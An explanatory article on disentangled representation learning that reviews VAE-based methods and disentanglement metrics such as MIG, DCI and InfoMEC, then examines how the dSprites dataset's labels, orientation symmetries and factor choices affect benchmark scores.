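# Disentanglement Benchmark Datasets and the Limits of Their Ground-Truth Labels

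## Factors, representations and the scores that compare them

A disentangled representation is a numerical description of data in which each number tracks one property of the thing described. For a drawing of a heart on a black background, one number might track the heart's size and another its horizontal position, so enlarging the heart would change only the size number. In an entangled representation, enlarging the heart would change several numbers at once, and none of them would correspond to size alone.

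Machine learning researchers have tried to get neural networks to produce such descriptions from unlabelled images since at least 1992, and many new methods appeared in 2017 and 2018. The descriptions are appealing because a person could interpret the numbers. Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, mention better-informed human decisions, easier debugging and simpler auditing as possible benefits.

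To check whether a network has succeeded, researchers need images whose properties they already know. The most common test set is dSprites, a collection of simple computer-drawn shapes; another is CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Researchers run the network on the images, then use a formula to score how its numbers compare with the dataset's labels. The score depends on the network, what the labels record, and the formula.

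### Where the images are supposed to come from

A factor is a property that varies across a dataset, such as shape, size or position. Nearly all work on disentanglement assumes a two-step process for generating images, described in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020). The process first draws a value for every factor at random, then makes an image from those values. A factor is a ground-truth factor when the dataset records the value used for each image.

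A model reverses this process. It takes an image and computes a list of numbers, called the representation, in which each number is a latent dimension. The model trains only on the images, and the researcher uses the factor values afterwards for scoring.

The field has no generally accepted formal definition of "disentangled", and the informal definitions differ. One requires that a change in a single factor change a single latent dimension. Another requires only that each latent dimension respond to at most one factor, so a factor can occupy two or three dimensions. In *Disentangling by Factorising*, Kim and Mnih (2018) adopt a definition in which each dimension corresponds to one factor, but call it "clearly a simplistic one" because it doesn't allow for correlated or nested factors. They consider it better suited to synthetic data than to most realistic data.

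### The VAE and the β-VAE

Most of the models in this literature are variants of the variational autoencoder, or VAE, a network trained to compress images into a few noisy numbers and rebuild them. It works like this:

1. An encoder network takes an image and outputs a mean and a variance for each latent dimension.
2. The program draws one random number per latent dimension from the Gaussian (bell curve) with that mean and variance.
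3. A decoder network turns the drawn numbers back into an image.
4. Training adjusts both networks so that the rebuilt image resembles the original, while a penalty keeps each Gaussian close to the standard one, with mean 0 and variance 1.

In symbols, training maximises the average over images $x$ of

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

where $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's output, $p(x|z)$ the decoder's, and $p(z)$ the standard Gaussian. The KL divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another. If the encoder output the standard Gaussian for every image, the penalty would be zero and the numbers would carry no information at all. Moving away from it pays off only where the rebuilt image gets sufficiently better.

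In an ordinary VAE, the weight β is 1. *β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017) changes only this weight, setting it above 1. Published values range from 4 to 250, depending on the dataset. According to *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018), the extra weight reduces the capacity of the bottleneck and pushes the code towards separate factors.

A decomposition that Kim and Mnih use helps explain why it should do that. Averaged over the dataset, the penalty is the sum of the information the code holds about the image and the distance between the overall distribution of codes and the standard Gaussian, whose dimensions are independent. Raising β penalizes both more heavily. Penalizing the distance encourages independent latent dimensions, as intended, but penalizing the information makes the reconstructed images worse, and past some point the code no longer holds enough information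 to recover the factors. Kim and Mnih's model, FactorVAE, therefore adds a penalty on only the dependence between latent dimensions. They also point out that independence is not enough by itself, because a code of pure noise has independent dimensions too.

After training, researchers usually drop the noise and take the encoder's means as the representation.

### From looking at pictures to computing a number

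For years, researchers usually judged disentanglement by looking at latent traversals, which are rows of generated images made by changing one latent dimension and holding the others fixed. If a heart grows along the row and nothing else changes, that dimension seems to track size. *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) still described visual inspection as the standard way to evaluate these models.

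Traversals are good at exposing a model that has failed, but not at ranking two models that have partly succeeded. Kim and Mnih explain that a fair comparison would require inspecting many traversals, across many starting images, random seeds and points in training, and that human judges are slow and subjective. They nevertheless knew of no workable alternative to human inspection for data without ground-truth factors.

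Researchers turned to labelled datasets early to get around this problem. *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016) describes a test in which a simple linear classifier must identify the one factor that differs between two images, using the difference between their codes. The classifier is deliberately weak, so if it succeeds, the code must already separate the factors. More elaborate scores followed, often one per new method, and several require a little information theory to understand.

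### Entropy and mutual information

A dataset might contain four drawings of a disc that is small or large and sits on the left or right, with one drawing for each combination. Such a dataset is a full grid, meaning that it contains every combination of factor values exactly once.

Entropy measures how uncertain a value is before anyone looks. For a factor $v$ whose values have probabilities $p$, it is

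$$H(v) = -\sum p \log_2 p$$

and the unit is the bit. Size has two equally likely values, so its entropy is 1 bit, and so is the entropy of side. A factor with more values has more entropy: three equally likely shapes give about 1.58 bits, and forty equally likely orientations about 5.32.

Mutual information is the drop in that uncertainty once some other quantity is known:

$$I(v;z) = H(v) - H(v|z)$$

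It is 0 when the two are independent, and it reaches $H(v)$ when $z$ settles $v$ completely.

Suppose small and left are coded as 0, large and right as 1, and a model's first latent dimension is the sum, size + side. A sum of 0 means the disc is small, and a sum of 2 means it is large. A sum of 1, which occurs half the time, leaves the size as uncertain as before. On average, half a bit of uncertainty about size remains, so the sum carries half a bit of information about size and, by symmetry, half a bit about side. If the second latent dimension is the difference, size − side, it also carries half a bit about each. Together the two numbers determine the drawing exactly, but each depends on both size and side.

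### Scores that hold one factor still

*Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2022) sorts the scores by how they work. For the scores it calls intervention-based, the researcher fixes one factor, lets everything else vary, and checks which latent dimension stays constant.

The β-VAE paper introduced a score of this type. It takes pairs of images that share one factor's value, averages the absolute differences between their codes, and trains a linear classifier to predict the shared factor. Kim and Mnih found a flaw in this score. A code that captures all the factors except one can still score 100%, because the classifier can infer that the missing factor is the shared one when none of the captured factors stayed constant. They showed a β-VAE that did not encode orientation but still got a perfect score.

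Their replacement is the FactorVAE metric. In the implementation by Locatello and colleagues the steps are these:

1. Encode 10,000 random images and record the variance of each latent dimension. Discard dimensions that barely vary.
2. Choose a factor, fix it at a random value, and draw 64 images that share the value and differ at random in everything else.
3. Encode the 64 images, compute the variance of each latent dimension, and divide by its variance from step 1.
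4. Find the dimension with the smallest result. That dimension and the fixed factor make one vote.
5. After 10,000 votes, assign each dimension to the factor it accompanied most often. The score is the accuracy of this assignment on 5,000 fresh votes.

Kim and Mnih describe the metric as the classifier's error rate, but later papers report its accuracy, so higher scores are better. With five factors, random guessing gives an accuracy of 20%, so the scale does not start at zero.

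Step 2 requires a batch of images with one factor fixed and the rest free. A rendering program makes this trivial, and with a full grid one can look the images up. With a collection of found photographs, assembling such a batch may be impossible, or possible only for common values.

### Scores built from a table

The other scores need only labels for a sample of images. Each is computed from a table with one row per factor and one column per latent dimension, where each entry measures how strongly that factor and that dimension are related. The scores differ in how they measure this relation and in how they reduce the table to a single number.

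Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, fill the table with mutual information. For each of $K$ factors, the mutual information gap, or MIG, takes the latent dimension that tells most about the factor, subtracts what the runner-up tells, divides by the factor's entropy, and averages:

$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I(z_{\text{best}};v_k) - I(z_{\text{second}};v_k)}{H(v_k)}$$

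Dividing by the entropy puts a two-valued factor and a forty-valued factor on the same scale from 0 to 1. Subtracting the second-highest mutual information lowers the score when latent dimensions are rotated mixtures of factors. In the sum and difference example above, the two highest values are equal, so the MIG is 0. The subtraction also lowers the score when a second dimension repeats the first. Chen and colleagues computed the mutual information from the encoder's full noisy output in one pass over the dataset. Locatello and colleagues instead took the encoder's means for 10,000 images and sorted the values of each latent dimension into 20 bins, a choice that affects the score.

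SAP (Separated Attribute Predictability) also measures the gap between the top two latent dimensions for each factor, but it scores each dimension more simply. In *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017) fit a straight line that predicts a factor from one latent dimension and record $R^2$, the share of the factor's variation that the line explains. For a categorical factor, they record the accuracy of the best cut-off points. They then average the gaps across factors. Because the fit is linear, a dimension that follows a factor faithfully along a curve scores lower on SAP, although its mutual information with the factor is unchanged. Kumar and colleagues also note that a high SAP does not rule out one dimension capturing two factors, and that a good code can score low if two of its dimensions track the same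 factor.

Both gaps are computed factor by factor. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, think scoring should start from the latent dimensions instead. They distinguish three properties. A code is modular if each latent dimension carries information about at most one factor. It is compact if each factor occupies only one or a few dimensions. It is explicit if a simple rule, such as a linear one, recovers the factor from the code. They want modularity and explicitness but would drop compactness, and they use orientation as an example. An angle stored as a single number jumps from 360 back to 0 although the object has hardly moved. Its sine and cosine vary smoothly but take up two dimensions, so requiring compactness lowers the score of the more sensible code.

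Their modularity score goes dimension by dimension. It finds the factor about which a dimension is most informative, then computes

$$1 - \frac{\sum_{\text{other factors}} I(v;z)^2}{I(v_{\text{best}};z)^2\,(K-1)}$$

and averages over dimensions. A dimension with 0.8 bits about size and 0.2 bits about side gets 0.94. Squaring makes small leaks nearly vanish. Modularity also says nothing about coverage, since a code that ignores most factors can be perfectly modular. Ridgeway and Mozer pair it with an explicitness score for that reason: the average performance of simple classifiers that try to recover each factor value from the whole code.

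Eastwood and Williams arrived at much the same three properties independently, under the names disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, hence DCI. They train one predictor per factor on the whole code and extract from it an importance $R_{ij}$, which says how much the predictor relies on latent dimension $i$ for factor $j$. The original work used either a penalised linear model or a random forest, a collection of decision trees in which importance is the share of splits that use a dimension. Dividing a dimension's importances by their sum gives proportions $P_{ij}$, and the disentanglement of that dimension is

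$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j} P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}$$

which is 1 minus the entropy of the proportions. It equals 1 if the dimension matters for one factor only and 0 if it matters equally for all. The overall score, DCI disentanglement, is a weighted average in which dimensions that matter little count for little. Completeness is the same calculation along the other side of the table, and asks for each factor whether one dimension does the predicting. Informativeness is the prediction error.

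DCI disentanglement and modularity are not on the same scale. A dimension whose importances are split 0.8 to 0.2 between two factors scores 0.28 on DCI disentanglement and 0.94 on modularity.

The newest of these sets is InfoMEC, from Hsu and colleagues, who wanted to keep the three properties and get rid of DCI's dependence on how someone tunes the decision trees. Their table holds mutual information divided by the factor's entropy. Its three parts are:

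- InfoM (modularity): for each active latent dimension, the largest entry divided by the sum of that dimension's entries. The average, $m$, is then rescaled as $(m - 1/K)/(1 - 1/K)$, so that the worst case is 0 and the best is 1.
- InfoE (explicitness): how much a linear predictor with access to the whole code reduces the uncertainty about each factor, as a proportion, averaged over factors. For continuous factors this is $R^2$.
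- InfoC (compactness): the InfoM calculation carried out for each factor across the latent dimensions.

*Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* measures modularity with InfoM, which uses a ratio rather than a gap because a gap ignores everything below second place. For the 80/20 dimension, InfoM is 0.60. The paper estimates mutual information for continuous codes from the distances between neighbouring points, which avoids bins. It ranks modularity first of the three parts and compactness last, and notes that a code with more active dimensions than factors cannot be perfect on both.

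Four codes for the disc drawings illustrate the differences. "Separate" is (size, side). "Mixed" is (size + side, size − side). "Repeated" is (size, size, side). "Packed" puts both factors in one number, 2 × size + side, and leaves the other dimension constant.

| Score | Needs | Separate | Mixed | Repeated | Packed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE metric | images on demand | 1 | 0.5 (chance) | 1 | 0.5 (chance) |
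| MIG | labels | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| SAP | labels | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Modularity | labels | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| DCI disentanglement | labels | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| DCI completeness | labels | 1 | 0 | 0.68 | 1 |
| InfoM | labels | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| InfoE | labels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| InfoC | labels | 1 | 0 | 0.63 | undefined |

(SAP and InfoE use linear regression here, and the DCI rows use shares of splits, divided equally between interchangeable dimensions.)

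The packed code gets a perfect MIG of 1 even though its single working number mixes both factors, which makes it entangled. MIG measures whether each factor is encoded in a single number, but not whether two factors share that number. Carbonneau and colleagues therefore classify MIG as a measure of compactness.

### Why the images cannot settle the matter

All of these scores take the dataset's list of factors as given. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the images alone cannot determine that list. For any two or more independent factors with a continuous distribution, there are infinitely many invertible ways to recombine them into a new list with exactly the same distribution, even though every new factor depends on every old one.

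A two-dimensional Gaussian shows how. Let size $v_1$ and position $v_2$ be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A scatter plot of many draws is a round cloud, and a round cloud looks the same after any rotation. Define new factors along the diagonals:

$$u_1 = \frac{v_1+v_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{v_1-v_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

These too are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Raising $u_1$ by 1 while holding $u_2$ fixed increases size and position by about 0.71 each, so $u_1$ mixes the two equally. Now suppose a second program draws $u_1$ and $u_2$ at random, converts them back to size and position, and renders the picture. It produces the same images as the original program, equally often. The images alone therefore can't show which program made them, and any code a model learns from them must be entangled with respect to at least one of the two lists.

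The general proof reduces every other case to this one. It stretches each factor until its distribution is Gaussian, rotates or reflects the result to mix all the factors, and then undoes the stretching.

The theorem covers only continuous factors, while many benchmark datasets have a fixed number of values per factor. The same problem arises with discrete factors, as the disc drawings show. We can replace the factor "side" with "match", which is 1 when the disc is small and on the left or large and on the right, and 0 otherwise. Size and match are independent, each takes two equally likely values, and the four drawings also include every combination of their values. On these four images, a model that outputs (size, match) has a MIG of 1 against the size and match labels but 0.5 against the size and side labels.

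One could fairly object that nobody would call "match" a natural property of a disc, and the field has responded in roughly this way. Locatello and colleagues conclude that success has to come from inductive biases, meaning a model's built-in preferences for some solutions over others, and that these preferences have to suit the dataset. Hsu and colleagues conjecture that the true factors, or something close to them, give the simplest mapping from code to image. They add that the field has in the meantime settled for measuring how well a model recovers each dataset's designated factors. Eastwood and Williams had already noted that when the data fix the factors only up to a rotation, informativeness remains valid, but disentanglement and completeness depend on an arbitrary angle.

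A disentanglement score measures how well a representation agrees with a list of factors that somebody chose, so its usefulness depends on where that list came from.

### Three kinds of label

Some labels are the values that generated the image. For dSprites, a program received values such as "size 3, position 17" and drew the matching picture. Eastwood and Williams made their own dataset this way, rendering 200,000 images of a teapot with randomly chosen viewing angles and colour. These labels are always correct about what went into the program. The factors are independent because the programmer made them so, and anyone with the program can generate a new image with chosen factor values, which the FactorVAE metric requires.

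Other labels are settings of a physical apparatus. For the MPI3D dataset, researchers photographed objects on a robotic rig and recorded the rig's settings. They still controlled the factors and could step the rig through combinations of them, but the photographs also captured conditions that the researchers did not set and the labels do not record.

The last kind is human judgement. CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities, and its labels, called attributes, are yes-or-no answers about each picture, such as whether the person is smiling or wearing a hat. The attributes were not used to create the photographs, and a researcher cannot obtain a new photograph with one attribute changed. Kim and Mnih warn that human labels can be inconsistent and can omit factors that people find hard to identify.

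Kumar and colleagues nonetheless computed SAP on CelebA as though its attributes were generating factors, though they recognized the problem. Some attributes are correlated in the world, as beards are with being a man. Others may be correlated only in the dataset, for instance if its men happened to smile more than its women. Both kinds of correlation violate the independence that the two-step story assumes. A latent dimension that tracked only beards would still carry information about whether the person is a man, and a score based on mutual information would count that as entanglement.

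## dSprites: what its labels record and what they miss

Although the labels of dSprites correctly record what went into the drawing program, they can still describe the pictures badly.

Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017), in *dSprites*, describe images 64 pixels wide and 64 high, each with one white shape on a black background. The shape is a square, an ellipse or a heart. It has 6 sizes, 40 orientations and 32 positions along each axis, and with a single colour the total is

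$$1 \times 3 \times 6 \times 40 \times 32 \times 32 = 737{,}280$$

dSprites contains every combination of factor values exactly once, and its images have no noise. The file stores the images in a fixed order, with vertical position changing fastest and horizontal position next, so one can work out an image's labels from its place in the file.

Matthey and colleagues call dSprites a "unit test" in its README. In software engineering, a unit test is a small check that one component works. Programmers expect working code to pass, but don't treat passing as evidence that the whole program works.

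### Where the shapes came from

*Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* described the dSprites images in 2016, before the dataset had that name. It reports 737,280 images of hearts, ovals and squares, but counts only four factors: horizontal position, vertical position, scale and rotation. Shape also varied, but the paper left discrete factors to future work and did not include shape in its classifier test.

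The designers of dSprites also suspected that a network, like a young infant watching objects move and turn continuously, needs neighbouring images that differ very little. They therefore chose label values that kept the difference between successive images as small as a 64×64 picture allows. When they trained a VAE with β = 4 on thinned-out versions of the dataset with larger jumps between neighbours, the disentanglement score fell. The loss of training images did not fully explain the fall, because the same model still scored well on a subset of about 55% of the images that kept the small steps. The designers thus picked the label values partly to suit the method they were testing, and a model trained on dSprites has unusually favourable data.

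The need for labels came from the β-VAE paper. Higgins and colleagues first compared models by eye on celebrity photographs, faces and chairs. They had labels for the chairs' viewing angle but not for width or leg style, which β-VAE also learned. Their disentanglement score requires labelled factors with a balanced spread of values, which dSprites provides by including a drawing for every combination of values. DeepMind created the public dSprites repository in May 2017, according to the software index ecosyste.ms. In it, Matthey and colleagues refer readers to the β-VAE paper for the score.

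### Label by label

| Label | Values | Range | Step | Kind of quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | white | none | constant |
| Shape | 3 | square, ellipse, heart | none | categories without an order |
| Scale | 6 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.1 | continuous, with two ends |
| Orientation | 40 | 0 to 2π | about 0.16 | continuous, closing into a circle |
| Position, on each axis | 32 | 0 to 1 | about 0.03 | continuous, with two ends |

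Colour is one of dSprites' six official factors, but it never varies, so its entropy is 0 and MIG would have to divide by zero. The version in TensorFlow's catalogue drops colour and keeps the other five labels.

The three shapes have no natural order, but the files store each one as a number as well as a class. In galilai-group's *Source code for stable_datasets.images.dsprites*, the numbers are 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0. Treating them as quantities can be misleading. Suppose a latent dimension separates the shapes perfectly but puts them in the order square, heart, ellipse. It contains all 1.58 bits of information about shape, but its correlation with the stored numbers is 0.5, and a straight line through it explains only a quarter of their variation. The dataset also has no shapes between a square and a heart. *Topographic VAEs learn Equivariant Capsules* (2021) leaves shape out for this reason,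 because it trains on sequences in which one property changes gradually.

Scale and position are continuous quantities, but dSprites samples them in steps. The position steps are fine, since 32 values across a 64-pixel image put neighbours at most about two pixels apart. The scale steps are much coarser, and equal steps don't change the image equally. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 enlarges the shape's area by 44%, while going from 0.9 to 1 enlarges it by about 23%. The dataset has no images at the sizes in between, so its labels can't be used to test whether a model would handle them sensibly. *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology* (Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams, 2026) uses its own dataset of shapes, with factors sampled continuously rather than in fixed steps.

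Tonnaer, whose thesis also uses dSprites, classes orientation as cyclic, but the dSprites label is a number on a line from 0 to 2π. It therefore has the jump at the end of a full turn that Ridgeway and Mozer describe. Gupta and colleagues explain geometrically that a short piece of a circle is indistinguishable from a short piece of a line, but a single straight coordinate for the whole circle has to cut it somewhere.

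The β-VAE of 2016 avoided the cut by giving rotation two latent dimensions, which behaved like the sine and cosine of the angle. They lose nothing about a heart's direction, but a linear predictor can't turn them back into the label. For angles θ spread evenly round the circle, the variance of θ is π²/3, its covariance with sin θ is −1, and its covariance with cos θ is 0. The best straight-line fit therefore has

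$$R^2 = \frac{1}{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac{\pi^2}{3}} = \frac{6}{\pi^2} \approx 0.61$$

So a linear test would report that a model with perfect knowledge of the heart's direction explains 61% of its orientation.

### Different labels on the same picture

A heart looks the same only after a full turn, so its orientation can be read from the image. A square looks the same after a quarter turn and an ellipse after a half turn, even though the orientation label changes. Labels of 10°, 100°, 190° and 280° all produce the same square, so someone looking at it can narrow the label to those four values but can't tell which one the program used.

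Let $k$ be the number of times a shape repeats its appearance in a full turn. The natural smooth code for its orientation is $\cos k\theta$ and $\sin k\theta$, and the calculation above gives $R^2 = 6/(\pi^2k^2)$.

| Shape | Looks the same after | $k$ | Orientation bits missing from the picture | $R^2$ of a linear fit to the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | a full turn | 1 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Ellipse | a half turn | 2 | 1 | 0.15 |
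| Square | a quarter turn | 4 | 2 | 0.04 |

Averaged over the shapes, the images lack about one of the orientation label's 5.32 bits. No training method can recover that information, and the linear fit for squares is nearly useless even when the model has learned everything it can about a square's orientation.

Trained models reflect these symmetries. In the 2016 experiment, the two rotation dimensions went through one cycle per full turn for hearts, two for ovals and four for squares. *Unsupervised Object Representation Learning using Translation and Rotation Group Equivariant VAE* (2022) tests TARGET-VAE, a model that estimates an object's rotation directly. Plotting its estimates against the labels for each shape showed the same symmetries. Many of its estimates for squares differed from the labels by a multiple of 90°, but they still fit the images because a square looks the same after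 a 90° turn.

Researchers have repaired the problem in different ways. *Equivariant Disentangled Transformation for Domain Generalization under Combination Shift* (2022) keeps only orientations from 0° to 90°, which leaves 184,320 images. This keeps every combination of the remaining factor values but discards three quarters of the heart's orientations, which were never ambiguous. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) calls the orientation labels "degenerate" and gives squares a quarter turn apart the same label. Hearts keep all their orientations, but shape and orientation are no longer independent, because no square has a label above 90°. Either repair is defensible, but results from the two repaired versions and the original are not comparable, even when all three are called dSprites.

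### The fortieth angle

Matthey and colleagues write that they chose the smallest steps they could while "ensuring that all pixel outputs were different". But some of the 40 orientation values must produce identical images, whichever way they are evenly spaced around a circle.

dSprites has 40 orientation values, with a stated range of [0, 2π]. Both the TARGET-VAE paper and *A Generative Model of Symmetry Transformations* (2024) add that the values are linearly spaced. Read literally, the square brackets include both 0 and 2π, which are the same direction, and make the step 2π/39, or about 9.2°. The usual way to sample a circle is to leave out the end point, which would make the step 2π/40, or exactly 9°. Koulakis and Seibold (2026) do this for the cyclic factors of their own extended dSprites in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*.

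| | Both ends included (step 2π/39) | End point left out (step 2π/40) |
|---|---|---|
| First and last angle | same direction | 9° apart |
| Quarter turn | 9.75 steps | 10 steps |
| Half turn | 19.5 steps | 20 steps |
| Redundant images | 18,432 | 307,200 |

The published range of orientations implies that both end points are included, so only the first and last orientations should give the same image, apart from any rounding error in the drawing program. This is much less damaging than leaving out the end point, which would make squares and ellipses repeat exactly and leave over 40% of the dataset as duplicates. Anyone with the file can check by comparing an image at the first orientation with the one 39,936 places later, which has the last orientation and otherwise identical labels.

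The first and last of the forty orientation classes share an angle, which affects one image in twenty. A classifier would have to guess between the two classes for these images, so even for hearts its accuracy could not exceed 97.5%.

A step of 2π/39 also means that the quarter-turn and half-turn matches are inexact. A square's nearest quarter-turn copy is off by 2.3°, and an ellipse's nearest half-turn copy is off by 4.6°. The shapes cover on average 2% to 7% of the image depending on scale, so a square's sides are roughly 9 to 17 pixels long. Turning it by 2.3° moves a corner by a quarter to half a pixel. This may flip some edge pixels from black to white, and a network with enough capacity could perhaps learn to infer the original label from them. Koulakis and Seibold point to visible aliasing, the jagged edges of a shape drawn on a coarse grid, in the original dSprites after rotation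 and rescaling. A model that used such traces would score better on orientation for reasons unrelated to how well it captures a square's rotation. The table of missing bits treats near copies as identical, which seems the right approximation for a model that has to encode each image in a few noisy numbers.

### Colour, noise and a painting

Plain white shapes on black are an easy subject, and Locatello and colleagues included three harder versions of dSprites in their comparison of models. In all three, the program randomly alters an ordinary dSprites image each time it supplies one to a model, but leaves the labels unchanged.

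Color-dSprites gives the shape a randomly chosen colour. Noisy-dSprites keeps the shape white and fills the background with random pixel noise. *Measuring Orthogonality in Representations of Generative Models* (2024) describes Scream-dSprites as using a random patch of Edvard Munch's *The Scream* for the background and inverting the patch's colours inside the shape's outline. The shape's colours therefore depend on the patch, and the shape would nearly disappear over a mid-grey area.

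Each version therefore contains variation that no label records. In Color-dSprites, a shape's colour is as real a property as its size, and a good model may well give it a latent dimension, but doing so can't raise the model's scores. If a dimension mixes size with colour, it carries slightly less information about size, but it still scores as modular because there is no colour label to reveal the mixture. Results on these versions show whether a model can find the original five factors despite distractions, but not whether it keeps those factors separate from everything else in the picture.

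Leaving the added colour out of the labels was a choice. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* also adds colour to dSprites, but records it as a sixth varying property with four values, alongside shape, scale, orientation and the two positions. This gives 2,949,120 images, each with a known colour.

### Training on a quarter turn

The orientation problem still shapes work on dSprites, as an experiment from October 2026 shows. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) studies joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which are networks that learn without reconstructing images. A JEPA receives pairs of successive images and learns to give both similar codes, under a constraint that stops it from giving every image the same code. Under certain assumptions, including Gaussian factors, the code provably contains the true factors up to a rotation, so the mixing problem from the previous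 section's Gaussian example remains. DSReg adds a second step that picks one rotation by looking for latent dimensions that each affect as few pixels or image features as possible.

The dSprites test runs as follows:

1. Draw five independent numbers from the standard Gaussian, one each for shape, scale, orientation and the two positions.
2. Make a successor for each by multiplying it by 0.95 and adding a little fresh Gaussian noise, so that the second image resembles the first.
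3. Convert each number to its percentile and pick the factor value at that point of the grid. A very low number for scale, for example, gives the smallest size.
4. Look up the two images and train the encoder on many such pairs.
5. Freeze the encoder, fit the DSReg rotation without using any labels, and only then compare the result with the five original numbers.

Zheng and colleagues limit orientation to a quarter turn because over a full turn it "is not a function of the image", so the theory's guarantee could not hold for any method.

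They measure how much the encoder has captured by finding the best linear prediction of all five numbers from the whole code, which has an R² of about 0.53 on dSprites. Rotating a code doesn't change what a linear predictor can extract from it, so neither DSReg nor any other way of choosing the rotation can exceed this value. On Shapes3D, a dataset of rendered solids in a coloured room, the R² is 0.86.

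To test whether the model separates individual factors, Zheng and colleagues pair each factor with one latent dimension and average the absolute correlations. Over twenty runs, DSReg scored higher than β-VAE and a related model, β-TCVAE, even when each of those used the best of five β values. In a separate comparison over ten runs, DSReg's average correlation was 0.60, against 0.57 for an older method given the same information. An R² of 0.53 limits this average to about 0.73, the square root of 0.53, and the limit is lower if the encoder captures some factors much better than others. DSReg's result is therefore modest in absolute terms, and Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the encoder, which only partly meets the theory's conditions.

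Another encoder, or a non-linear predictor, might recover more of what the labels record, so the 0.53 doesn't measure how much of that information the dSprites images contain. It is also an average over five factors, so it can't show how much of the shortfall comes from orientation.

Two features of the labels do make the task harder, however. One is the grid, which rounds continuous values and so loses detail. A continuous Gaussian number can't be recovered exactly from one of three shapes, so the best possible R² is about 0.79 for the number behind shape and about 0.92 for the one behind scale. Averaged over all five factors, this rounding alone would still allow an R² of roughly 0.93, so it explains only a small part of the gap.

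The other feature is the square, which remains a problem after the restriction. Limiting orientation to a quarter turn gives every picture a single orientation label, but a quarter turn is also the square's complete cycle. At the last angle before 90°, the square is only a few degrees away from looking as it did at 0°, yet the Gaussian values behind those two pictures are at opposite extremes. For squares, which make up a third of the dataset, the labels therefore still represent a circular factor as a line.

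## Scoring a model on dSprites: how factor sizes and bins change the number

The number of values a factor takes also affects a model's score, even when the labels match the images perfectly. In dSprites, shape has 3 values and orientation has 40, and every metric needs a rule for combining such unequal factors into one score.

To see the effect of these rules, suppose a model has three latent dimensions that perfectly store an object's horizontal position, vertical position and scale. None of them depends on the object's shape or orientation.

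dSprites is a full grid, so all values of a factor are equally likely and the factor's entropy is the logarithm of their number. Natural logarithms give the entropy in nats, and base-2 logarithms give it in bits.

| Factor | Values | Entropy in nats | Entropy in bits | Gap ÷ entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 3 | ln 3 = 1.10 | 1.58 | 0 |
| Scale | 6 | ln 6 = 1.79 | 2.58 | 1 |
| Orientation | 40 | ln 40 = 3.69 | 5.32 | 0 |
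| Horizontal position | 32 | ln 32 = 3.47 | 5 | 1 |
| Vertical position | 32 | ln 32 = 3.47 | 5 | 1 |

MIG is the average of the last column. One dimension contains all the information about scale and the next most informative dimension contains none, so scale scores 1. Each of the two position factors scores 1 for the same reason. No dimension contains any information about shape or orientation, so they score 0. The MIG is 3/5, or 0.60.

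### Changing the list of factors

dSprites could also have listed position as a single factor with 32 × 32 = 1,024 values and an entropy of 10 bits. The horizontal dimension would then carry 5 of those bits and the vertical dimension the other 5. The two would tie for the highest mutual information with position, so the gap for position would be 0. Scale would be the only one of the four factors with a gap, and the MIG would fall to 0.25, even though the images and the representation are the same.

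This change barely affects the FactorVAE score. With five factors, the representation scores 0.60, because the metric always identifies a fixed position or scale and never a fixed shape or orientation. With the positions merged, it scores between 0.50 and 0.58, depending on how the code breaks ties between the two position dimensions. These ties occur because fixing the position keeps both dimensions constant, and the metric can assign both to the same factor.

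Leaving out a factor also changes the score. Without shape, the MIG of the invented representation would be 3/4, or 0.75. Do and Tran (2019), in *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations*, left out shape when they computed the DCI scores with a linear model. Such a model has one weight per latent dimension when it predicts a quantity, but when it predicts a category, such as shape, it has one for each combination of dimension and class. The DCI formulas allow only one weight per dimension for each factor.

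Colour, the constant factor, does more damage. Its score is 0 divided by 0, which numerical software usually returns as "not a number", and averaging that with the other five values also gives "not a number". A programmer could count colour as 0 or 1, which would give the invented representation 0.50 or 0.67, but dropping colour is the sensible choice because a model can't succeed or fail at representing something that never changes. The FactorVAE metric would still produce a number with colour included, but it would be misleading because "fixing" colour leaves a batch completely random. Even a perfect representation would miss those votes and score about 5/6.

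### How much a bit is worth

MIG is a plain average over the five dSprites factors, so shape and orientation each count for a fifth of the score. A model therefore gains as much from learning the three shapes as from learning all forty angles. Because shape has fewer values, each bit of information about it counts for more. One more bit about shape, held by only one dimension, raises the MIG by 1/(5 × 1.58), or 0.126, while one more bit about orientation raises it by only 0.038.

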